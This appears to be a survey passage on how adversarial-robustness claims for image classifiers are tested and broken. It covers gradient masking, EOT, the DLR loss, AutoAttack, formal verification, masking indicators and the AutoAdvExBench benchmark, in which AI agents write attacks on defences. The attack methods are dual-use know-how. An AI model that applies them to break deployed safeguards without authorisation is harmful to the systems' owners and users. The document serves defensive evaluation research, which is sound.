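A defence called Sabre, which processes each picture before a network classifies it, went wrong in several of these ways. Its developers published it at a leading security conference, with the claim that it was three times as robust as the best existing defence. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, broke four successive versions:

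1. The developers had tested the first version with BPDA, although the true gradient was available and more useful. Carlini removed the approximation, and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%.
2. The second version added a rounding step with a supposedly smooth substitute. The substitute's slope had the wrong sign almost everywhere, so the search moved away from the failures. With a correct approximation, Carlini reached a 100% success rate on a CIFAR-10 model he had trained with the developers' code.
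3. The third rounded its inputs with no substitute at all. PGD made no progress, and accuracy appeared to be 90%. Carlini switched the rounding off during the search and back on for the final check, and accuracy was 0%.
4. On the fourth, PGD *raised* accuracy to 100%. Carlini reversed the direction of every step, and accuracy fell to 4%, which is worse than guessing among ten labels.

### Models that use chance

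Stochastic gradients come from models with a random component, such as one that shifts or blurs each picture differently every time. A step that raises the loss for one random draw may lower it for the next. The remedy is called expectation over transformation (EOT). The tester computes the gradient for n separate draws of the model's randomness, r₁ to rₙ, and follows the average:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f_r(x), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L\big(f_{r_i}(x), y\big)$$

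The noise in this average shrinks in proportion to √n, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred gradients at every step.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, show how much this can matter. The defence makes noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network. When they plotted its loss, they saw tall spikes, which largely disappeared once they held the random draws fixed. The rule for combining the predictions hid the gradient as well. They therefore ran the search on a copy of the model that took a plain average, then tried the resulting pictures on the real one. On 100 CIFAR-10 pictures with a budget of 8/255, accuracy fell with each improvement:

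| Search | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% |
| PGD on the copy with a plain average | 32.6% |
| The same, with EOT | 27.5% |
| The same, with more steps, more draws and another loss | 11.3% |

The last search used up to 400 steps with up to 100 draws at each, or as many as 40,000 gradients per picture.

### Gradients that vanish

Some defences run a computation in a loop, for example by adjusting a picture repeatedly until it resembles the training data. To compute the gradient, the chain rule multiplies the slopes of all the rounds. Over fifty rounds, a slope of 0.5 shrinks the gradient by a factor of about 10¹⁵ and a slope of 2 enlarges it by about as much, which makes it useless for the search in both cases. Athalye and colleagues avoid this problem by writing the picture as x = h(z), where the function h produces only pictures that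 the loop would leave unchanged, and searching for the best z. The gradient then doesn't have to pass through the loop.

A very confident network can make the gradient of cross-entropy vanish without any loop, and here the remedy is a different loss. The Carlini–Wagner loss is one option, but rescaling the logits can still distort it. Croce and Hein therefore divide it by the gap between the highest and the third-highest logit. They call the result the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

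$$L_{\mathrm{DLR}}(x, y) = -\,\frac{Z_y - \max_{i \neq y} Z_i}{Z_{(1)} - Z_{(3)}}$$

Z₍₁₎ and Z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest logits. If the logits are 12 for the correct label "cat", 8 for "dog" and 4 for "truck", the loss is −4/8, or −0.5. Multiplying every logit by a thousand doesn't change the loss. The published CIFAR-10 model whose gradients vanish scored 81.3% on unaltered pictures. Croce and Hein's search lowered its accuracy only to 79.7% with cross-entropy, but to 41.2% with a version of the DLR loss aimed at each wrong label in turn.

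### A loss that leads the wrong way

Even a search that always found the highest loss could miss a failure, because the model may classify the highest-loss input correctly. Suppose two altered pictures of a cat lie within the budget. On the first, the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 34% and two other labels 33% each. On the second, it gives "cat" 45%, "dog" 50% and "truck" 5%. The classifier gets only the first picture right, but cross-entropy is higher there, at 1.08 against 0.80, so a perfect maximiser would return the first picture and miss the failure. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. Inconsistent losses were a theme in five of the 13 defences they examined.

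The logit difference ranks those two pictures correctly, but it can mislead the search in another way. Following it means raising the leading wrong label's logit and lowering the correct label's. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Imbalanced Gradients* that these aims can conflict. Suppose an input is a single number, now at 0, that may move by up to 2 in either direction. Near 0, moving right lowers the correct label's logit at a rate of 3 and the wrong label's at a rate of 1. The difference improves at a rate of 2, so the search goes right. It may end at +2 with the model still correct, while the failure is at −2, where the wrong label's logit is higher than the correct label's.

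The gradient in this example is neither zero nor noisy, and Ma and colleagues found that the usual tests for obfuscated gradients don't detect the problem. They address it by pursuing one aim at a time at first, then switching to the full loss. They tried this on 17 adversarially trained defences, and for six of them it lowered measured robustness by more than 2% beyond the best single attack they compared it with. One major cause of the problem was label smoothing, a training technique that discourages a network from becoming fully confident in any label.

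### Too few steps and other bad settings

The search can also miss failures because the tester chose poor settings. With a budget of 8/255 and a step of 1/255, a search that starts from the original picture can't reach the edge of the allowed region in five steps. With a step of 16/255, a pixel value at one edge can only stay there or jump to the opposite edge, so the search never tries the values in between.

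Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size the loss usually stops rising after a few steps, so a search of 1,000 steps may be little better than one of 100. Their alternative, Auto-PGD, starts with a step size of twice the budget. At preset checkpoints, it halves the step size and returns to the best point found if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving.

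Adjusting the step size during the search helps, but less than changing the loss does. With cross-entropy loss, accuracy averaged over 43 models was 54.8% under the most successful fixed-step version of PGD and 54.0% under Auto-PGD. Switching to the DLR loss lowered these figures to 50.5% and 48.5%.

Programming errors can distort results in either direction. Sabre's developers compared it with an adversarially trained digit network that they had implemented incorrectly. They reported that attacks succeeded against that network more than 70% of the time, when the established figure was about 11%, and this made Sabre look like a larger advance than it was. The first version of Zhang and colleagues' evaluation had a bug that allowed changes ten times as large as the budget, which made the defence they were testing look weaker than it was. One of the defence's developers found the bug, and for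 the corrected version Zhang's team saved the altered pictures and checked them with a separate program. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) still describes robustness evaluations as particularly sensitive to settings and implementation details.

### The record on image classifiers

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, whose developers claimed white-box robustness without a certificate. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The researchers broke six of these completely, reducing accuracy to between 0% and 9% within the budgets the developers had chosen. They broke the seventh partly, reducing accuracy to 55%. The other two used forms of adversarial training. The method of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a related method kept 15% at about half the budget.

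In 2017 hardly any developers tested a new defence with an adaptive attack, a search redesigned for that defence, but by 2020 nearly all of them did. Tramèr and colleagues attacked 13 defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had already been tested this way, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Most added no robustness. The researchers chose defences that illustrated different ideas, so their result doesn't estimate how often defences fail in general, but they reported every defence they had selected. All the developers who replied agreed that the attacks worked.

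The developers had often borrowed their adaptive attacks from work on an earlier defence, with little thought about how their own defences differed. Tramèr and colleagues used simpler attacks that relied only on known techniques. They concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, since no single strategy would have broken all 13 defences. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests that conclusion by measuring whether language models can write such attacks on their own. Its designers considered the task hard for the models of the time, but not intractable.

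Croce and Hein ran a broader, less tailored survey, using AutoAttack with the same settings on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Among the 49 models without a random component, accuracy under attack was lower than the published figure in all but one case, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and by more than 30 in eight. One digit classifier's accuracy fell from 64% to 0%. In the exception, the figures differed by 0.03 points, and the developers' search had used far more computation, with 180 restarts of 200 steps.

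The same error has since appeared in privacy research. Model inversion attacks use gradients to reconstruct the pictures a network was trained on. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found that developers built defences that altered the gradients but kept testing them with fixed attacks. Simple adaptations of the attacks to these defences recovered substantially more private information.

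### AutoAttack and the RobustBench leaderboard

AutoAttack consists of four searches:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, for 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD with the DLR loss, for 100 steps towards each of nine wrong labels.
- FAB, a gradient-based search for the nearest failure, also for 100 steps towards each of nine labels.
- Square Attack, with 5,000 queries to the model.

Croce and Hein combined different kinds of search because each kind sometimes fails badly. The table gives the accuracy remaining after each search on five of the networks they tested.

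| Network | Cross-entropy | DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, digits | 90.6% | 90.6% | 93.7% | 88.6% | 88.5% |
| CIFAR-10 model with vanishing gradients | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| k-winners-take-all | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
| Adversarial interpolation training | 71.4% | 37.5% | 39.0% | 66.9% | 36.5% |

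The gradient-based searches nearly agree on the first network, as we would expect from the conjecture of Mądry and colleagues. The last network is one of the defences in which Ma and colleagues found strongly imbalanced gradients. They found that the imbalance affects cross-entropy too, which may explain why the cross-entropy search did so poorly on this network.

AutoAttack became a standard largely because it leaves the tester nothing to tune. Two laboratories testing the same model should get nearly the same figure, and a developer can't weaken the test by choosing convenient settings. But testing an image that survives takes the equivalent of at least 8,800 forward passes. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* puts the time needed for two of the most robust CIFAR-10 models at about 115 and 177 hours.

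Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, to be used alongside adaptive attacks. Carlini and colleagues had argued a year earlier that tests without adaptive attacks are "of very limited utility", and Carlini criticised Sabre's developers for treating AutoAttack as an adaptive attack. Croce and Hein also worked with Zhang and others to break the "ensemble everything everywhere" defence using an adaptive attack. On a second dataset, CIFAR-100, that attack succeeded over 85% of the time, compared with 52% for AutoAttack.

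The RobustBench leaderboard uses AutoAttack to rank defences. The paper that introduced the leaderboard, *RobustBench* (2020), rules out classifiers that have zero gradients, contain random components or run an optimisation loop on each input. These features correspond closely to shattered, stochastic and vanishing gradients. The organisers reason that they usually make gradient-based attacks harder without making the model much more robust. The organisers also invite adaptive evaluations from outsiders, especially where AutoAttack's checks suggest that its robustness estimate is too high.

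For each model, RobustBench lists the accuracy under AutoAttack and the lowest accuracy known under any attack. For networks that rely on adversarial training alone, the two are usually identical or within a tenth of a percentage point. The larger gaps come from networks that add another defense. For k-winners-take-all, more restarts of Square Attack lowered accuracy from 18.5% to 7.4%. The accuracy of a network with a component based on differential equations dropped from 71.3% to 64.2% when evaluators tested it on images they had altered to fool the simpler network it was built on.

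In April 2026, the top entry for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 had 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on unaltered pictures. It is a very large network from 2024, adversarially trained with 300 million synthetic pictures. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 robust models in this category, none newer than 2024. In a talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini said progress on the problem had plateaued after several years of roughly steady gains.

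*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) took the network that now leads the table and added a step that removes small variations in its internal values. It reported a record AutoAttack figure of 75.28%, which would put the modified network first, and Bunzel names that network the most robust model on that basis. Evaluators then repeated the search with BPDA to get past the added step, and the figure fell to 73.10%, slightly below that of the same network without the step.

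## How can one tell a robust model from a weak search?

When a search finds no change to a picture that makes the model fail, the model may be robust there or the search may be too weak. To find out which, evaluators can try to prove that no allowed change to the picture causes a failure. The share of pictures with such a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and the search gives an upper bound. Evaluators can also test the search itself, for example by running it on a model they built to contain a failure.

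### Exact verification

A verifier is a program that takes a network, an input and a budget, and tries to prove that no change to the input within that budget alters the label. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) wrote this problem as a mixed-integer linear program, a list of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers, and gave it to a commercial solver.

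Most of a network is linear already, because each layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. The main exception is the rectified linear unit, which computes y = max(x, 0). Suppose the verifier knows that x lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. It can then describe the unit with a variable a, which is either 0 or 1, and four inequalities:

$$y \ge x, \qquad y \ge 0, \qquad y \le u\,a, \qquad y \le x - l(1-a)$$

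If l = −2, u = 3 and a = 0, the third inequality makes y at most 0, so y is 0, and the first then requires x to be 0 or less. If a is 1 instead, the fourth inequality makes y at most x, so y equals x, and the second requires x to be 0 or more. The inequalities therefore allow exactly the values that the real unit can produce.

The verifier adds the budget, which keeps each input value within ε of the original, and the condition that some wrong label scores higher than the correct one. The solver then either finds values that satisfy everything, which are an adversarial example, or proves that none exist, which is a certificate. Gradient masking doesn't affect the solver because it doesn't rely on the slope of the loss. However, the method requires every part of the network to be linear or made of linear pieces.

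Verification can be slow because each variable a can double the number of cases. The problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every instance. Tjeng and colleagues avoided most of this work by first computing bounds, l and u, on each unit's input for changes within the budget. If l is above zero or u is below zero, the unit can't switch and needs no variable. In one digit classifier with 4,804 units and a budget of 0.1, only 121 units per picture could switch on average, and verification took 3.5 seconds. Its developers had trained it to be easy to certify. In a network of the same design trained adversarially with PGD instead, 546 units could switch, and verification took 136 seconds on average.

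### Faster but looser bounds

Bound propagation works forward through the network without searching through cases. It computes a range that must contain each unit's value, and ends with a lower bound on the correct label's lead. If that bound is above zero, the picture has a certificate.

The simplest version, interval arithmetic, gives each unit a fixed minimum and maximum. Suppose an input x ranges from −1 to 1. One unit computes max(x, 0), another computes max(−x, 0), and the correct label's lead is 1.5 minus their sum. Each unit lies between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic allows a sum as high as 2 and a lead as low as −0.5, and it can't certify the label. But the two units can't both equal 1, because the first equals 1 only when x = 1 and the second only when x = −1. Their sum is never more than 1, so the smallest possible lead is 0.5.

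Linear bound propagation tracks this dependence by bounding each unit with a straight line in x. Within this range, the first unit never exceeds (1 + x)/2 and the second never exceeds (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x, so the two units sum to at most 1. The lead is therefore at least 0.5, which certifies the label.

On larger networks, these certified bounds are usually loose too. The methods that produce them are incomplete, meaning they can fail to certify an image that is robust. Tjeng and colleagues compared several incomplete methods with the exact answer on small digit networks. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the largest distance that any of them could certify was less than half the true distance to the nearest failure.

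Current verifiers combine the two approaches. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the verifier α,β-CROWN took first place. It first computes linear bounds and tightens them by gradient ascent. If they remain too loose, it uses branch and bound, which picks a unit that could switch, treats "on" and "off" as separate cases, computes tighter bounds for each, and splits again where necessary.

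### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing needs no analysis of the network's interior, so it works on networks of any size. The developer builds a new classifier g from the original classifier f. To label a picture, g makes many copies of it, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs f on each copy and returns the most frequent label.

Suppose f gives the top label with probability at least p_A under the noise and every other label with probability at most p_B. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that g's label can't change within an ℓ2 distance of

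$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because a normally distributed value falls below 1.28 standard deviations 90% of the time. If p_B is simply 1 − p_A, the radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The formula describes the worst case, in which a flat boundary separates the two labels. If f returns "cat" for 90% of noisy copies, a flat boundary must be 1.28σ away, so an attacker has to move the picture that far before "cat" loses its majority. If the boundary has any other shape and the percentage is the same, the attacker has to move the picture at least as far.

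With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, the radius is 0.64, which is small for a colour picture with 3,072 values. Changing every value by 8/255 produces a change of ℓ2 size 1.74, so a radius of 0.64 covers an ℓ∞ budget of only about 3/255. A larger σ gives a larger radius for the same p_A, but the heavier noise also makes f less accurate.

The evaluator has to estimate p_A by sampling, so the certificate holds only with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%. At that confidence, the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ with 100,000 noisy copies, even if they all receive the same label. The certificate applies only to g, not to the developer's original network, f.

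### A range instead of a single figure

An evaluator who has both a search and a verifier can report a range for robust accuracy. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test pictures correctly. A search breaks 350 of these, which leaves 550, so robust accuracy is at most 55%. A verifier certifies 400 pictures, so robust accuracy is at least 40%.

| Pictures | Number | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled from the start | 100 | Not robust |
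| Broken by the search | 350 | Not robust |
| Neither broken nor certified | 150 | Unknown |
| Certified | 400 | Robust |

The true robust accuracy on these 1,000 pictures is between 40% and 55%. A better search would lower the upper end, and a better verifier or more computing time would raise the lower end. The search and the verifier must use the same model and perturbation budget. An ℓ2 certificate for a smoothed classifier, for instance, can't be combined with an ℓ∞ search on the original network. If the search finds a successful attack on a picture that the verifier has certified, one of the two programs has a bug.

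The width of the range depends on the verifier as well as the network. For one digit classifier, Tjeng and colleagues could only place robust accuracy between 69.2% and 85.6%, because the solver reached its 20-minute limit on 16% of the pictures. They then set most of the network's smallest weights to zero, which barely changed its accuracy on unaltered pictures but narrowed the range to 81.7% to 85.0%.

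### How close gradient search comes to the exact answer

Evaluators can count the failures that a gradient search missed if a verifier can determine, for every image, whether any allowed change would cause a misclassification. Tjeng and colleagues did this for four networks that classify digits. The networks shared a design, but their developers had trained each one to be certifiable at a different budget. The last column, calculated from their results, includes only digits that the network classified correctly before any change and that some allowed change would cause it to misclassify.

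| Budget (ℓ∞) | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy under PGD | Exact robust accuracy | Breakable digits missed by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.1% | 95.9% | 95.6% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 95.8% | 90.5% | 89.3% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 88.6% | 77.3% | 74.2% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 73.9% | 60.8% | 51.0% | 43% |

At the smallest budget, PGD missed one breakable digit in nine but overstated robust accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. At the largest budget, an extreme change on a scale from 0 to 1, it overstated robust accuracy by almost ten points. None of these networks had a component designed to disturb the gradient.

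Most of the missed failures were near the limit of the budget. When the nearest failure is close to the original picture, a search can reach it from a large part of the allowed region, but when it lies just inside the limit, that part may be tiny and a random starting point will probably fall outside it. Tjeng and colleagues measured this with one random start per picture, so restarts would have recovered some of the misses. They point out that a developer could make a network appear robust to PGD by training it so that its failures lie just within the budget.

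*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) compared distances instead. The researchers trained a digit classifier with only 72 hidden units and ran the Carlini–Wagner search on ten digits, aiming at each of the nine wrong labels. A verifier called Reluplex then looked for a closer failure, halving the remaining range of distances until it had located the nearest one to within 0.001. Under the ℓ∞ norm, Reluplex finished in only 38 of the 90 cases, and in those the nearest failures were on average about 12% closer than the ones the gradient search had found.

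In many cases the gap was 30% or 40%. The gradient at the original picture pointed away from the nearest failure, and the search settled on a more distant one. Taking a small step towards the nearest failure before starting was enough to fix this, but random steps didn't help much. If the search did badly on a digit with one target label, it also often did badly with the others. An evaluator who relies on random restarts may therefore see good results on average while the search repeatedly fails on the same few inputs.

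The researchers also used the verifier, Reluplex, to test adversarial training as a defence. On the 35 cases that Reluplex completed for both networks, adversarial training increased the average distance to the nearest failure from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. No future attack can change that result, though it applies only to this small network and these ten digits.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

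The largest network that Tjeng and colleagues verified had 107,496 units and classified CIFAR-10 pictures. For perturbations of up to 8/255, the solver ran out of time on only 0.31% of the pictures, so robust accuracy was between 22.4% and 22.7%. The network was easy to verify because its developers had trained it for certification, but this training also reduced its accuracy on unaltered pictures to only 27%.

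The 2025 competition included 25 sets of problems. The standard image sets used networks with about 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, two datasets of small colour pictures. The largest network was VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of its problems allowed only one pixel to change. Network size alone is therefore a poor guide to what a verifier can prove, because the difficulty also depends on the number of input values that may change, the budget and the training method.

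Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are harder still to verify. The competition's two vision transformers had two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters because their designers had shrunk them to make verification feasible. The models labelled about 60% of unaltered pictures correctly, and the perturbation budget was 1/255, an eighth of the usual size.

Verifiers can have bugs too. A tool in the competition earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. When tools disagreed, the organisers accepted a claimed failure only if the tool supplied an input that produced it. One of the problem sets, SoundnessBench, is designed to test the verifiers.

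### Signs that the gradient is useless

For most networks that people use, certificates cover too little to settle the matter, and the evaluator has to judge the search. Athalye and colleagues, who broke seven of the nine defences described in the previous section, listed five signs of gradient masking:

- A single-step search succeeds more often than a search with many steps.
- A black-box search succeeds more often than a white-box search, even though it has less information.
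- A search without any budget still fails on some inputs. It shouldn't, because it could turn every picture into the same grey square.
- Random sampling finds failures that the gradient search misses.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate, although it includes every change that the smaller one allowed.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) describes a CIFAR-10 network, trained on single-step adversarial examples, that labelled 71% of unaltered pictures correctly. Its accuracy rose to 77% under FGSM with a budget of 8/255, and to 88.5% when the budget doubled. Its accuracy was 0% under PGD with the smaller budget.

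Gomes also tested a less obvious case, a published defence called Feature Scatter. PGD did slightly better than FGSM against it, a larger budget helped, and a search with an unlimited budget fooled the model on every picture. A black-box search beat PGD by only half a percentage point. An evaluator checking the list would probably have seen little cause for concern, yet accuracy was 67.5% under PGD and 39% under AutoAttack. Gomes therefore proposes another sign, a large gap between a single-step search and the strongest available one, and argues that masking is a matter of degree. One proposed measure of masking is the angle between the gradient at the original picture and the direction in which PGD finally moves it.

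Athalye and colleagues had warned that their list might not cover every case, but developers came to treat it as a test that a defence could pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found a counterexample. Parametric noise injection adds random noise to a network's weights and learns during training how much to add. Its developers had reported none of the five signs. Popovic and colleagues combined it with adversarial training on 100 ImageNet classes and compared it with the same kind of network without noise, using a budget of 4/255:

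| Network and search | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Without noise, PGD | 50.9% |
| With noise, PGD | 60.6% |
| With noise, PGD on gradients averaged over 25 draws | 44.5% |

The noise appeared to add almost ten points of robust accuracy. Once the search averaged out the noise using expectation over transformation (EOT), the network with noise scored about six points lower than the one without it. The same reversal occurred with a budget of 2/255 and with a vision transformer on all 1,000 classes. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an EOT search to the checklist but caution that even this may not expose every case.

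### Measuring the search as it runs

The signs of masking compare the results of whole searches. An evaluator can also check whether each part of a search works as intended.

The Slope metric, which Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, in *Slope*, published in 2021, tests a single step. The gradient predicts how much the loss should rise after a small step of size η, and one more run of the network gives the actual rise. Slope is the predicted rise divided by the actual one. Under an ℓ∞ budget this is

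$$S(x) = \frac{\eta \sum_i |g_i|}{L(x+d) - L(x)}$$

With slopes of 0.4, −0.1 and 0.02 and a step of 0.01, the predicted rise in loss is 0.0052. If the loss actually rises by 0.005, S is 1.04 and the gradient is a good guide. If the loss falls by 0.002, S is −2.6 and the step has set the search back. If the gradient is zero, S is zero.

Pintor and colleagues tried this on four models. At the points they plotted, S was slightly negative for k-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps only the largest numbers in each layer. It was zero for a network trained with defensive distillation, which makes a network so confident that the gradient of cross-entropy vanishes. When they computed the loss from that network's logits instead, S was 1.003. S was 0.26 for an ordinary network and 1.19 for an adversarially trained one.

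The paper treats any value of 1 or more as a good sign, which is too lenient, because a value of 50 would mean that the loss had risen by only a fiftieth of what the gradient predicted. Slope also doesn't measure what happens after the first step. In the earlier example of imbalanced gradients, where the search moves right and the failure is on the left, the loss rises just as the gradient predicts, so S is 1 even though the search misses the failure.

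A later paper with the same two lead authors covers the whole search. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, defined six automatic alarms in 2022 and paired each with a remedy:

| Indicator | When it triggers | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Replace the faulty step on the backward pass (BPDA) |
| Unstable predictions | The loss varies by 10% or more across tiny random changes to the input | Average the gradients (EOT) |
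| Silent success | The search passed through a failure but returned a later input that isn't one | Keep the best input found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The loss was still improving noticeably in the last ten steps | Use more steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The input fools the simplified model used for the search but not the real one | Adapt the search to the whole defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The search fails even without a budget | Change the loss |

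The versions of PGD in the four most popular software libraries for robustness tests returned the last input they tried, even if an earlier one had fooled the network, so a successful search could go unreported.

Pintor and colleagues applied the indicators to seven published defences, using 100 test inputs for each. At least one indicator triggered for every original evaluation, and the reported accuracies ranged from 32% to 85% or more. After they applied the remedies, accuracy fell to between 0% and 9%. No indicator triggered for two evaluations they considered sound, one of an ordinary network and one of an adversarially trained network.

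A standard search could also have overstated robustness. Against a defence that detects and rejects altered pictures, Auto-PGD reduced accuracy to 3% with the cross-entropy loss but only to 68% with the DLR loss, although DLR was usually the better of the two on the defences in the previous section.

The last indicator is harder to interpret. It triggered for all six recent robust classifiers that Pintor and colleagues tested, and they concluded that those evaluations were unreliable. But one failed search in a sample of ten is enough to trigger it, and a search without a budget can get stuck at changes far larger than those the reported accuracy covers. When Gomes ran plain PGD without a budget on a network from one of the same papers, it caused a misclassification for every picture. Later attacks have also barely changed the RobustBench figures for networks that rely on adversarial training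 alone. In these cases the indicator probably reflects a weakness of the particular search more than a serious error in the reported accuracy.

Even when no alarm goes off, a stronger search may still find more failures. Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which can remove known kinds of bugs but can't show that no bugs remain.

### Planting a failure for the search to find

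A more demanding check is to give the search a problem with a known solution. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, introduced such a check in 2022 and called it the binarization test. It keeps the defended network except for its last layer, so whatever hinders the gradient in the earlier layers stays in place. For each test picture, the evaluator does the following:

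1. Create random variations of the picture. Some lie well inside the budget, and at least one lies exactly at its limit.
2. Run them all through the network up to its last layer and record the resulting values, called features.
3. Train a new last layer with two labels, one for the original picture and the inner variations and one for those at the limit. It must get every one of them right.
4. Run the original search on this new classifier, starting from the original picture.

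The variation at the limit is within the budget and has a different label from the original, so the evaluator knows that at least one adversarial example exists. A search that can't find it, or another like it, is too weak to support a claim that the real network has no failures. A search's score is the share of pictures on which it succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 95%.

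The original evaluations of 11 out of 13 published defences failed the test. Two of the 13 defences had not been broken before. For one of these two, the search found the planted failure on only 4% of pictures. The researchers found in the code that some of the network's internal statistics kept changing during the search. They froze these statistics and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75. The search then passed the test with a perfect score, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from the reported 60.15% to 1% or less.

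The other defence was a detector, which rejects pictures that look altered. A search against it has to both fool the classifier and avoid rejection, so Zimmermann and colleagues ran two versions of the test. In the first, the detector accepts the planted failure. A search could pass this version while ignoring the detector, so in the second the search must find a failure that the detector rejects. The original evaluation scored 26% on the first version and 63% on the second. With a search that took the detector into account, the score rose to 99% and the defence's accuracy dropped from 99% to below 12%.

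The test also passed two flawed evaluations. In one, the search was set up to change whatever label the network gave, instead of moving away from the correct label, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The planted problem can't reveal this error, because its classifier starts out right on every picture. In the other evaluation, the planted problem was too easy, and random sampling alone solved it more than 75% of the time.

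The evaluator has to choose the difficulty carefully, because even a good search fails if the problem is too hard. Adding inner variations or moving the boundary closer to the planted failure makes that failure harder to find. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the search almost always succeeds, then checking that random sampling with a similar number of attempts does much worse. If no version gives the search a near-perfect score, or if random sampling does about as well, the evaluation isn't credible.

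A search with a low score can still be useful. For four of the defences, later attacks greatly reduced accuracy but still failed the test, which suggests that even better attacks exist. A perfect score doesn't prove robustness, because the planted failure is a random point at the limit of the budget, and a network's own failures may be harder to reach. The test also replaces the last layer, so it can miss a problem there. Defences with an unusual last layer need their own version of the test.

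### The same search in different software

Evaluators usually take their search from a software library, and the choice of library can matter as much as the choice of search. *AttackBench* compares 102 attack implementations under the same limit on forward and backward passes, and gives each a score called optimality. For each network, it plots accuracy against the budget ε under every attack, then draws a curve through the lowest accuracy that any attack reaches at each budget. The smaller the area between an attack's curve and this best curve, the higher its score, up to a maximum of 1. The final ranking uses the average score over nine networks.

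In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a summary of the results, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) report that σ-zero (for the ℓ0 norm), DDN (for the ℓ2 norm), PDPGD and Auto-PGD consistently did best. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in the AdvLib library and 26% in the ART library. Such gaps often come from small details, like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. Some implementations crashed or mishandled label numbering.

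An evaluator could run the weaker version in good faith and report a robust accuracy that is far too high. A highly ranked attack can also miss failures, because the benchmark compares each attack with the best of the others rather than with the exact answer, so a failure that all 102 attacks miss doesn't lower any of their scores.

### Letting AI agents attack the defence

The remaining check is for someone else to attack the defence with a search designed for it. Few defences get this check, because it takes an expert's time. *AutoAdvExBench* measures whether AI agents could do it instead. The benchmark started from more than 600,000 papers, narrowed to 211 with suitable defences and public code. Most of the code would not run after a few hours of effort, which left 51 working implementations. The benchmark also includes 24 implementations from an online course, which contain similar defences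 in tidy code written for teaching.

In *AutoAdvExBench*, an agent receives a defence's code, 1,000 pictures and a budget, and it succeeds if it cuts the defence's accuracy to less than half its normal level. In the first version, from March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on the real defences, breaking 11 of 51 (21%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on the course exercises, breaking 18 of 24 (75%), but it broke only 13% of the real defences. In a later version, Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and 79% of the exercises, and a combination of several agents broke 37% and 87% respectively. These models are well over a year old, so the scores probably understate what current agents can do.

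The designers divided the task into four stages, which shows where Claude 3.7 Sonnet got stuck on the 51 real defences. It got 31 to accept a picture and return probabilities in the required form, and it made 22 of those differentiable. A single FGSM step worked on 13, and a full PGD search worked on 11. In one case the agent replaced a step that had no gradient with a step it made up, summing the picture's pixel values, which gave the search no useful direction. The agent never found a fix when a gradient existed but pointed the wrong way. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, mostly because the models kept calling functions that this version doesn't have.

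An agent that breaks a defence shows that the defence is not robust. An attempt cost between about $0.50 and $4 in the first version. An agent's failure is weak evidence that the defence works, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet never obtained a usable gradient on 29 of the 51 defences.

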